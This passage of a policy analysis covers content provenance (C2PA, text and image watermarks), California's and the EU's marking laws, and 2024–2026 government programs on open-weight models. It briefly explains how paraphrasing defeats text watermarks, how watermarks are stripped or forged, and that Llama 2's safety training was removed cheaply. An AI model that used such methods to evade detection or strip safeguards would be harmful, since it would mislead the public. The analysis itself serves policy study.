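The main standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When someone takes a picture, a C2PA camera computes a hash, a short string that depends on every byte of the file and changes completely if a single pixel changes. The camera puts the hash in a record called a Content Credential, along with other facts such as the device and the time, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to the camera's manufacturer.

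A viewer's software recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks the signature and confirms that the certificate's issuer is on a list the coalition maintains. If everything matches, the file is exactly what the device signed. Cropping the picture breaks the match, but the editing program can sign a new record that links to the original, so the viewer can follow the picture's history.

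The signature covers the file, not the scene in front of the lens, so a camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. A bug can also let a camera sign an image it did not take. In September 2025 a user found that he could make a Nikon Z6III do this by combining the image with another in multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost their proof.

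More often the record disappears. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that helps people document abuses on video, explains that signed records are designed to stop matching a file once it is cropped or converted to another format. If the program doesn't sign a new record, the picture has no valid provenance, and WITNESS found this to be one of the most common ways that records get lost on major platforms. Social networks shrink and recompress most uploads, so they strip the records from real pictures as well as fake ones.

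Even an intact record helps only if a platform shows it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social networks. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to open.

Provenance can also endanger the people it is meant to help. Someone who films a police beating may need to prove that the video is real without revealing who made it, and a record of the device, time and place can identify her. If a camera signs everything with one key, an investigator who has one of her pictures can find the others. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign photographs by default but use each certificate only once, which prevents such matching. She can turn signing off, but if most real videos carry a signature, officials will find it easier to dismiss hers as a fake. Legal scholars call the benefit liars get from such doubt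 the "liar's dividend".

### How a text watermark works

Signed provenance records work well for files. Text is harder because anyone can copy the words without the file, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In a watermarking scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to pick a random share of the vocabulary before each token, and makes the tokens in that share somewhat more likely. The favored list changes at every step, so a reader shouldn't notice a pattern. A detector with the key can rebuild each list and count how often the text used a favored token.

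Text written without the watermark should contain favored words only at the rate chance predicts. If the lists cover a share γ of the vocabulary and *G* of the text's *m* words are favored, the usual test, given in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), is

z = (G − γm) / √(mγ(1 − γ))

If γ is 25% and the text has 200 words, chance alone would produce about 50 favored words. If the detector counts 90, then z = 40/√37.5, so the count is about 6.5 standard deviations above what chance predicts.

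Under the normal approximation, a score that high would occur by chance in about one in 31 billion texts. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this approximation works only for large enough samples. The exact calculation gives about one in 1.5 billion, so a false alarm is about 20 times more likely than the approximation suggests. The difference is harmless here, but *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that detectors using the approximation falsely flag more human writers than their designers expect.

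Short or edited text is much harder to judge. Suppose a detector requires a z of at least 4 and each word's list depends only on the word before it. Replacing one word then weakens the evidence from two, because it removes that word's evidence and changes the list for the next word.

| Text | Favored words expected by chance | Favored words found | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 50 | 90 | 6.5 |
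| 200 words, 40 replaced at random | 50 | 76 | 4.2 |
| 200 words, 100 replaced at random | 50 | 60 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 words, 500 replaced at random | 250 | 300 | 3.7 |
| 40 words, unedited | 10 | 18 | 2.9 |

The detector would catch only the first two texts. A paragraph the length of a social media post has too few words for reliable detection, and a student who asks a different model to paraphrase an essay removes most of the signal. A developer could strengthen the signal by favoring the listed words more heavily, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) points out that this makes the writing worse.

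Error rates also vary a lot between models. *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) tested one detector on 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts for each of two models. The detector caught at least 99.6% of the marked texts for each model, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of the unmarked texts for one and 15.4% for the other. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a watermarked AI. It would wrongly accuse about 11 students at the lower rate and about 139 at the higher rate, which is more than the number who cheated. Punishing students on such evidence would be reckless, but a newspaper using the same detector to choose which letters to examine more closely could tolerate more errors.

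Detecting a text watermark also requires the AI company's cooperation, since only someone with the key can run the detector. Publishing a free detector removes that dependence, but it lets a cheat keep editing the text until the detector finds nothing.

### What people actually see

Hidden marks in images hold up better than text watermarks because an image has millions of pixels in which to hide a signal. Google said in November 2025 that SynthID, its watermarking system, had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content. Google uses the system widely, but a SynthID detector can't identify output from a model that never added the mark.

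Determined people can remove image marks too. UnMarker, a program that University of Waterloo researchers published in 2025, strips watermarks without knowing how they work, and it cut the detection rate for the sturdiest schemes they tested to at most 43%. People can also forge marks. While arguing against a bill in 2024, a coalition of technology trade groups told California legislators that University of Maryland researchers had broken every watermarking method then available and had inserted false marks into real images. Forgery is a real weakness because a false mark could discredit a genuine photograph of a crime.

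Even when a mark survives, platforms often ignore it. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on major platforms in 2025, and the platforms labeled about 30% of them.

Partial labeling can make deception easier. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures online come from AI, and 10 of those 200 are meant to deceive. If every honest user of AI marks their pictures and no liar does, the 10 deceptive pictures will be among 810 unmarked ones, which viewers will have more reason to trust. Josh Becker, the California state senator who wrote the state's transparency law, has since acknowledged that visible labels can imply that anything without one is authentic. Labels would work better if platforms described unmarked pictures as of unknown origin, as a 2024 California bill would have required.

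### Why a marking mandate falls hardest on open models

A company that runs a closed model can watermark everything the model produces, but users of an open-weight model can delete the step that adds the mark. The sample code released with Stable Diffusion, an open image model, in 2022 added an invisible watermark, and users quickly learned to switch it off by editing the code. Developers can also build a watermark into a language model's weights by training it to favor certain words, but further training can remove that tendency.

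A legislature that wants every AI image marked therefore has no good way of treating open models. Exempting them would leave out the tools that a careful liar would choose, while requiring marks that users can't remove may in effect ban open models. The legislature can also order websites to stop hosting models that don't mark their output, which would make them harder to find but not stop people from downloading them from abroad. Other detection methods also work less well for open models. A company can keep a copy of everything its model generates and let people search the collection, but nobody can do this for models running on thousands of private computers.

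Restrictionists would gain little from a watermark mandate. A watermark doesn't stop a model from helping with a biological weapon or escaping human control, the dangers that concern Amodei and Yudkowsky. Unsurprisingly, the people who have pushed hardest for marking mandates are mostly outside the dispute over open weights.

### California's AB 3211

Assembly member Buffy Wicks' bill AB 3211 would have covered nearly every company that handles synthetic media. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the June 2024 version required developers to put "maximally indelible" watermarks in images, audio, video and text, publish a free detector, and have outside experts try to break the marks. Large platforms would have had to label what their users posted, and makers of cameras and recorders would have had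 to let users mark real recordings, with personal information left out by default.

The bill made no exception for open models. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the bill's definition of a provider included people who offer AI systems under free and open-source licenses. The June version also barred websites from hosting systems that did not add the required marks. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* warned that this ban could seriously hamper the development of open-weight models. In Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that AB 3211 was in some ways more aggressive than SB-1047, the testing bill that Buterin was wary of, because it had no threshold to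 protect startups.

Supporters included the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the SEIU California labor union and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which sponsored the bill. They argued that clear marks would greatly reduce, but not eliminate, election disinformation, fraud and sexual deepfakes. The Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and NetChoice opposed the bill, as did Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group that wanted the bill to focus on the most harmful content.

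The trade groups claimed that no program could watermark text, but Google had announced a text watermark a month earlier. Their complaint about platforms was better founded. A platform can mark what its own AI tools make, but it had no reliable way to recognize the output of a rival's model, and the bill would have fined it for failing to do so. Wicks agreed to reduce the maximum penalty from the greater of $1 million or 5% of global revenue to $50,000 per violation, or $500,000 for intentional or grossly negligent ones, and to delay the start until July 2026.

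PetaPixel's *Adobe and OpenAI Support California Bill Requiring Labels on AI Images* (2024) reported that Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI had switched to supporting the bill by late August, after earlier criticism that it was "unworkable". BSA, a software trade group that includes Adobe and Microsoft, had also objected to it, according to TechRepublic. All three companies belong to C2PA, so the law would have required others to do roughly what they were already doing. OpenAI opposed SB-1047 the same month, so a company's support for watermarks is little evidence of whether it would accept limits on dangerous models.

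The Assembly passed AB 3211 by 62 votes to 0, but the bill never reached a final vote in the Senate. CalMatters' *AB 3211* shows that a senator had it moved to the inactive file on 31 August 2024.

### The California law in force

The legislature passed a narrower bill by Becker, SB 942, the same year. It took effect on 2 August 2026 and at first covered only developers whose systems had more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that checks for it. Text is exempt. Violations cost $5,000 each, and TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that each day counts as a new violation.

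Wicks' AB 853, signed in October 2025, added duties for other companies. Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye* that the law enacted large parts of AB 3211, including provisions on open-source developers and hosting sites. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check uploads for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and model-hosting sites may not knowingly offer systems that fail to add disclosures. From January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must build in provenance signing. It will be on by default, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, but photographers can opt out.

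Becker's SB 1000 revised the law again. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026 and that it took effect immediately. The bill removed the million-user threshold, so the law now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. It also requires hidden disclosures only "to the extent technically feasible" and lets developers direct users to someone else's checking tool, which helps small projects that can't afford to run their own.

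The bill had no registered opponents when the Assembly committee analyzed it in June. GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting platform, then joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in objecting to its licensing rules. Under SB 942, a developer that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the marking feature and revoke the license of any licensee it knows has removed the feature. The coalition argued that open-source licenses are perpetual and irrevocable, and that the law already covers people who modify and deploy a system.

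Some defenders of free software sided with the legislature. In *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!* (2026), written for the charity Software Freedom Conservancy, Bradley Kühn replied that GitHub had misunderstood how free-software licenses work and that the AI systems in question aren't free software anyway. WITNESS agreed and pointed out that the GPL, a common free-software license, also ends for anyone who violates it. WITNESS wanted to keep revocation because it thought nothing else would stop a licensee who strips out the disclosures.

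The dispute may matter less than either side suggests. By August the draft applied only to "identifiable" licensees and did not require developers to monitor anyone. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, an engineer's commentary on that draft, concluded that the clause would have almost no effect on a developer who publishes weights for anonymous download. If so, it would also have almost no effect on an anonymous person who downloads the weights and removes the mark, and WITNESS wants to close that gap.

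The rule for hosting sites is a bigger threat to open models. Because the million-user threshold is gone, from January 2027 the rule will cover the weights of even a hobbyist's project. The commentary predicts that Hugging Face and similar sites will respond by filtering automatically, blocking Californian users, or requiring developers to certify their models. The rule's effect depends largely on what a court would consider feasible. The August draft would have required disclosures to be extraordinarily difficult to remove, which no developer can promise once users have the weights. The rule will barely affect open models if a court excuses developers on grounds of feasibility, but otherwise publishing them in California could be illegal.

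### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. The duties apply from 2 August 2026, although an amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue.

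The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its requirements, but not from Article 50. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June, and Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. According to GitHub, the code is gentler on open-source developers in practice, accepting that they can do their part by using a model's documentation to tell users about good marking practice.

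| Rule | Status | What it covers | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3211 | Failed in August 2024 | Images, audio, video and text | Covered, and sites could not host unmarked systems (June 2024 version) |
| SB 942 | In force since 2 August 2026 | Images, audio and video | Covered above a million monthly users until SB 1000 |
| AB 853 | January 2027 for platforms and hosting sites, January 2028 for devices | Provenance data and model hosting | Sites may not knowingly host systems that add no disclosures |
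| SB 1000 | In force since 30 September 2026 | Images, audio and video | Covered at any size, as far as feasible |
| Article 50 | From 2 August 2026, with a transition for existing systems | Images, audio, video and text | Covered, with a notice in the documentation accepted under the code |

*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, reports that the chairs of the European group that drafted the marking rules said California's law had helped them and that the two were aligned. But the two differ on open models. The European code asks an open developer to inform users and leaves the duty to mark with whoever builds a product on the model, while California also puts pressure on the sites that distribute the weights. The European approach does not try to catch people determined to deceive. California's approach probably can't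 catch them either, and it may drive honest small developers away from hosting sites.

### Timing

Rules requiring watermarks on AI output came too late to use an adaptation buffer. Stable Diffusion's weights became public four years before California's and Europe's rules took effect, and people can keep using old models without any mark. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, sites that turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, many of them built on open models, had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Watermarks would not help much even if all these sites added them, because a schoolgirl suffers from a fake nude whether or not her classmates believe it is real. A watermark might have helped a Hong Kong company that lost $25.6 million after fraudsters faked its finance chief on a video call, but only if the fraudsters' tools had added marks and the call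 software had checked for them.

Signing real content works equally well however capable attackers' models become, provided that their hacking tools can't steal the signing keys. But it spreads slowly. If people replace a quarter of their phones each year and only phones made from 2028 onward sign pictures, about half the phones in use at the end of 2029 still won't. Old photographs will never have a signature from the moment of capture.

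### Who has paid

Companies have paid for most of the work on signed provenance. They wrote the C2PA standard, and camera makers developed cameras that sign their photos to sell to customers. The BBC, which British households fund through a license fee, helped found the coalition behind the standard, but governments have mostly encouraged signing without paying for it. In January 2025, for example, American, Australian, British and Canadian security agencies jointly recommended Content Credentials, the signed metadata that the standard defines.

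Public money has gone mainly to detection. Between about 2016 and 2024, DARPA ran two research programs, Media Forensics and Semantic Forensics, to build software that spots manipulated media. In November 2024, the governments and foundations behind a new network of national AI safety institutes announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, with the largest share from South Korea. The total is less than half the prize money set aside for DARPA's cyber contest.

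American support has since become less certain. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for misinformation research, saying that such work could be used to infringe on free speech. The AI Action Plan, published three months later, nevertheless recommended federal help for courts dealing with deepfake evidence. California has long had a law that requires officials to study provenance and plan for its use, but only once the legislature funds the work.

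Detectors that look for traces of AI without relying on a watermark are the only tools that might catch an unmarked fake from an open model. They need constant retraining as models improve, and a company that sells a detector has little reason to publish the detector's failures. Public money would be well spent on independent tests of these detectors, like AISI's tests of AI models' hacking ability.

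A large broadcaster can buy signing certificates and hire engineers, but a village newspaper or a lone photographer in a war zone may need help to do so. If a certificate and some technical support cost $500 a year, supplying 10,000 small newsrooms and human-rights groups would cost $5 million a year. These figures are guesses. An independent body would need to issue the certificates, because a government that knew which key belonged to which witness could use the list to find them.

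## Government programs of 2024 and 2025 that backed open models and defense

While legislators in California and Brussels wrote marking rules that are hardest for open models to meet, other officials published plans that welcomed those models. The US Commerce Department reported on open weights in July 2024, and the Trump administration, the British government and the European Commission all published AI plans in 2025. Each government also promised some kind of defense. Which agency had to do the work, with what money and by when, helps show whether officials saw defense as a condition of openness.

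### Why NTIA chose to monitor open weights

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department whether the government should limit the publication of powerful models' weights. The department gave the question to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

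NTIA counted only marginal risk, the danger that publishing a model's weights adds beyond the danger from closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and open models already in circulation. Suppose a beginner's chance of completing some harmful task is 1% with a search engine, 1.5% with a closed model, 1.9% with the open models already available, and 2% with a new open model. Publishing the new model adds 0.1 percentage points, even though it doubles the beginner's chance compared with a search engine.

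Judging a model by the risk it adds is fair for a single release, because blocking a model that adds a tenth of a percentage point would prevent only that much risk, but the method works badly for a long series of releases. Ten such models would raise the chance of harm from 1.9% to 2.9%, though each would look nearly harmless by itself. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what a beginner could do in 2024, would show the accumulated risk.

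The agency had little evidence for such comparisons. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter reported that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Nobody knew how much easier it would be to get dangerous help by modifying a future open model than by tricking a closed one. It was also unclear how much difference better information would make to someone who still needed laboratory skill and materials. Researchers had, however, removed the safety training from one version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, for less than $200.

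NTIA argued that a ban would cut off evidence, because outside researchers learn a great deal from published models. It acknowledged that proof that a model is too dangerous to publish might therefore arrive only after someone has published it. Its solution was to monitor closed models, since open ones tend to match them within months or years. It called this interval, the diffusion lag, the "policymaking runway".

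Under NTIA's *Recommendations*, officials would keep a list of risks, each with early indicators, thresholds and prepared responses. They would consider acting once an indicator had passed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. They could ban publication of the weights, let the public use the model only on the developer's servers, or order hosting sites not to carry it. They could also leave the weights unrestricted and instead control physical materials or strengthen the likely targets, which NTIA thought would often reduce risk more.

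The agency left the government to set the thresholds, and the 2025 trial with laboratory beginners shows that they would be hard to use. If the government had decided to act once AI doubled a beginner's success rate on a typical task, officials could not have told from the trial whether AI had passed that threshold, because the results were consistent with both no benefit and more than a doubling. A much larger trial could give a clearer answer and would cost little compared with the decision it would inform.

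The lag is also short. Recent estimates put it at four to eight months, and Congress rarely passes a law that quickly, so a quick response would have to rely on powers the government already has. NTIA suggested export-control law as one possibility. The Commerce Department used export controls against an AI model in June 2026, but that model, Fable 5, was closed.

NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks, and much of its advice was about hiring people who could. The advice had been out for only six months when President Trump rescinded Biden's order. Part of the monitoring continued at NIST, where the Commerce Department reorganized the AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026). CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is the kind of runway measurement NTIA wanted.

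Under NTIA's scheme, developers could keep publishing weights as long as the measurements stayed reassuring. If the results were bad, possible responses included defense and restriction. This openness therefore depended on monitoring, which the government only partly funded.

### The defensive items in America's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration was warmer toward open models. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), officials praised them as useful to startups, academic researchers, and businesses with data they can't send to an outside company, and hoped that American open models would become global standards. They left the decision to publish weights to the developer, and proposed making computing power easier to rent, widening researchers' access to it, and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* contrasts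 this with Biden's order, which included little about open models, and with NTIA's report, which was friendlier but had less power to set the agenda.

The defensive proposals are scattered through the rest of the plan. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center where companies that run critical infrastructure could share warnings about threats to AI security. Banking and other American industries have centers of this kind, but Cybersecurity Dive noted that this would be the first not tied to one industry. The plan also notes that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money. Under the plan, AI tools are expected to keep these owners ahead of attackers, but it contains no proposal to buy the tools for them.

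The biosecurity section has only three recommendations. Two concern DNA synthesis screening, and the third, on testing AI models, repeats a recommendation from the previous section word for word. None covers vaccines, protective equipment or outbreak detection.

On deepfakes, the plan recommends that NIST "consider developing" its existing tests of detection software into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. It also recommends that the Justice Department issue guidance on a possible standard for deepfake evidence to agencies that hold hearings. These measures would help judges decide whether a recording is genuine but would not help voters who see it on their phones.

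CAISI would lead tests of whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems. The officials reasoned that rival countries would probably soon have the same dangerous capabilities found in American models. NTIA had made nearly the same argument about closed and open models. DARPA would lead research on understanding and controlling AI systems, the item most closely related to loss of control.

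Most of the defensive items name an agency, though the screening requirement does not. None gives a sum of money or a date. Only Congress can appropriate money, but White House officials could have said how much they would ask for. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) reported the nearest thing to a deadline, which was that officials expected to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months. That period would have ended in late July 2026, more than three months before the screening policy appeared.

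The plan treats openness and defense as separate matters. None of its recommendations makes publishing weights depend on finishing a defense or offers a defense to compensate for publication. Later events support this reading. BARDA ended its 22 mRNA vaccine projects the month after the plan appeared, and the administration's support for open weights did not change.

### Washington's turn toward testing

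The administration became more active in AI security after AI hacking ability jumped in April 2026. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI who had co-signed the Action Plan, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which has deadlines, unlike the Action Plan.

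| Measure | Source | Lead agency | Money | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for sharing AI threat warnings | Action Plan | Homeland Security | None named | None |
| DNA screening for federal grantees | Action Plan | None named | None named | None |
| Forensic guideline for deepfakes | Action Plan | NIST | None named | None |
| Security tests of frontier models | Action Plan | CAISI | None named | None |
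| Cyber tools for hospitals, banks and utilities | 2026 order | Homeland Security, through CISA | Existing budgets | 2 July 2026 |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | 2026 order | Treasury | Existing budgets | 2 July 2026 |
| Voluntary review of new models | 2026 order | Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security | Existing budgets | 1 August 2026 |

The order comes closer than anything before it to the thresholds NTIA wanted, but only for hacking capabilities. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. NTIA had wanted officials to publish as much of the test results as possible so that outsiders could judge the decision, and classified tests make that harder.

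A developer that declines faces no consequences. The order also expressly does not authorize a mandatory license for the "publication, release, or distribution" of a model, a phrase that covers publishing weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Chinese laboratories, which publish most of the capable open-weight models, have little reason to show them to the National Security Agency.

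The review could also shorten defenders' lead. If an open model with the same ability appears five months after a closed model is ready, a review that keeps the closed model from trusted partners for a full month leaves them four months with it instead of five. With a lag of four to eight months, they lose between an eighth and a quarter of the head start. Developers can avoid this loss by submitting a model before they finish it. The government might find important flaws during the review, but the month is useful only if someone in the government uses it to repair software, which the order does not require.

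The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. A senior official said it would stop companies from wasting effort on the same flaws, and that engineers from industry and government would help fix them (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Gold Eagle passes confirmed flaws to software makers through a reporting system at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said developers of open-source AI models were taking part but did not name them, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

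Removing duplicates would help the volunteers who were overwhelmed by AI-written reports. If ten companies scan the same library and each reports the same 50 flaws, the maintainer receives 500 reports. Reading them at half an hour each takes 250 hours, and a clearinghouse that merged the duplicates would cut that to 25. The maintainer would still have 50 flaws to repair, and it is unclear how much of that work the engineers will do. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

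The order's most ambitious defensive item may also be the least certain to be carried out. It directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. Glasswing had the most trouble reaching these organizations. Five months later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the White House had left CISA out of its public discussions of a new task force on AI. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could stumble in working with operators of critical infrastructure.

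By late 2026, the federal government had moved toward testing AI models and occasionally restricting them. The Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Both actions affected closed models. Developers of open-weight models faced a voluntary review and were otherwise subject to the policy of July 2025. As a result, a closed model that its maker can monitor and switch off may face more scrutiny than an equally capable open model released six months later.

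A sensible argument for testing closed models first is that they usually reach dangerous capabilities first, and the results could guide decisions about open models. NTIA had this in mind. But the 2026 order does not specify what officials should do about open weights if the tests find dangerous capabilities, so they would have to improvise, as they did with Fable 5.

### Britain's plan and its resilience grants

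Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, is mostly about economic growth. Its author, Matt Clifford, co-founded Entrepreneur First, the investor behind the def/acc program for founders. He made 50 recommendations, including increasing public computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. The plan encourages public bodies to share open-source tools but contains little about open weights.

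Clifford asked the government to keep expanding AISI, including its research on societal resilience, and to enlarge its systemic safety grants. These pay outsiders to study how AI could harm the systems people depend on, such as banking and healthcare, and how to make those systems more robust. The government had promised £8.5 million for the grants in May 2024. The first round, which opened that October, offered £4 million for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each.

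A grant of that size might support two researchers for a year. The whole £8.5 million was about $11 million, well under half of DARPA's prize money for the AI Cyber Challenge. The grants are useful because few companies would pay to study weaknesses that their whole industry shares, but the grants cover only research. A hospital that learned from one of these projects that it needed a backup for its scheduling software would have to find the money elsewhere.

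A month after the plan appeared, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million from public and private backers, including Anthropic, for research on keeping AI systems to their intended purposes.

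AISI has delivered more than most of the bodies the American plan relied on. By late 2026 it had tested Mythos Preview, measured how far open models trailed closed ones at hacking, and publicly released its testing software. Those measurements can support either a restrictionist's argument for delay or an open-source advocate's argument that the danger is still modest. The British government treated defense as separate from openness, and had money and staff for at least part of the defensive work.

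### The European Union's two sets of plans

The European Commission set out its AI policy and its defenses in separate documents. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is largely about computing power, including very large data centers that the Commission calls AI gigafactories. The Apply AI Strategy of that October encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products. The Commission mainly wanted to depend less on American companies, which is a version of the commercial case for open weights.

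The Preparedness Union Strategy, from March 2025, has 30 actions for dealing with wars, natural disasters, pandemics and cyberattacks. The best known is its advice that households should be able to manage without help for 72 hours. In July the European Commission added strategies for stockpiling essential goods and for medical countermeasures. Russia's war against Ukraine and the experience of Covid did more than AI to prompt these plans, but they are still useful against AI misuse, because three days of food and water help a family through a blackout whether a storm, a saboteur or a criminal using an open model caused it.

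Their weakness is that the Commission can urge preparation but controls little of the money. National governments run most hospitals and emergency services, and households buy their own supplies. Poor households, which are the most likely to need emergency food, are the least able to store it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to attaching conditions to openness. It exempts developers of open models from some of the paperwork that other developers must complete, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. These duties concern only the model itself. Publication does not depend on whether Europe has enough vaccines or well-defended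 hospitals, so here too the preparedness plans are separate from the rules on open models.

### ROOST and open-source tools for online safety

A much smaller program uses openness to build defenses. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, builds free software that helps websites find harmful material, especially images of child sexual abuse. Its backers, which include Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox, several foundations and Eric Schmidt, pledged more than $27 million for its first four years, or about $7 million a year. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that heavy regulation could paralyze AI, and the White House later quoted the remark in its Action Plan.

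Large platforms have their own tools for detecting abuse images, but small forums and game companies usually can't afford them. The traditional method compares a hash of each uploaded picture with the hashes of known abuse images, so it misses pictures newly generated by an AI model. Detecting those requires software that can judge new material, which small companies can't easily build because possessing examples of abuse to train it on is a crime in most circumstances. Shared tools solve much of this problem.

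ROOST's first products came largely from code that companies had already written. Osprey, which began at Discord, lets a platform write rules about suspicious behavior, such as an adult's account contacting dozens of children in an hour. Coop, a console where human moderators review flagged material, uses software that ROOST acquired from the startup Cove. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that ROOST had helped test. A platform gives either model its written policy and a piece of content, and the model outputs a decision on whether the content breaks the policy, along with its reasoning.

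These tools work on an upload regardless of which model produced it or whether its maker left a watermark in place. They don't help on a site whose owner wants the material. Publishing the code probably gives abusers little help, because each platform can keep its own rules private.

Weeks after the summit, Schmidt co-wrote the strategy that would bar publishing the weights of models as skilled as expert virologists. His support for open safety tools is consistent with that strategy because he objects to publishing particular dangerous abilities. As with DARPA's contest, Google and OpenAI gave up nothing by contributing. The pledges run until about early 2029, after which websites that rely on the software will need someone to pay for its maintenance.

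## The July 2026 open-weights letter and the case against restriction

The Trump administration's 2025 plan left developers free to publish their models' weights, but a year later that freedom was in doubt. In mid-July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The release worried investors and led officials in Washington to discuss a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to check Chinese models for stolen intellectual property. The administration later accused Moonshot of stealing American technology for K3, according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026). Such accusations usually concern distillation, training one model on the outputs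 of another. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that officials were considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

On 24 July, a week after Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter did not mention China or Moonshot. Google and OpenAI were not among the first signatories but joined over the weekend. Willison counted 235 companies on 2 August, and Microsoft put the total at more than 270 companies and organizations the next day. The signatories include Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but not Anthropic. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two security companies that had early access to Mythos Preview, also signed.

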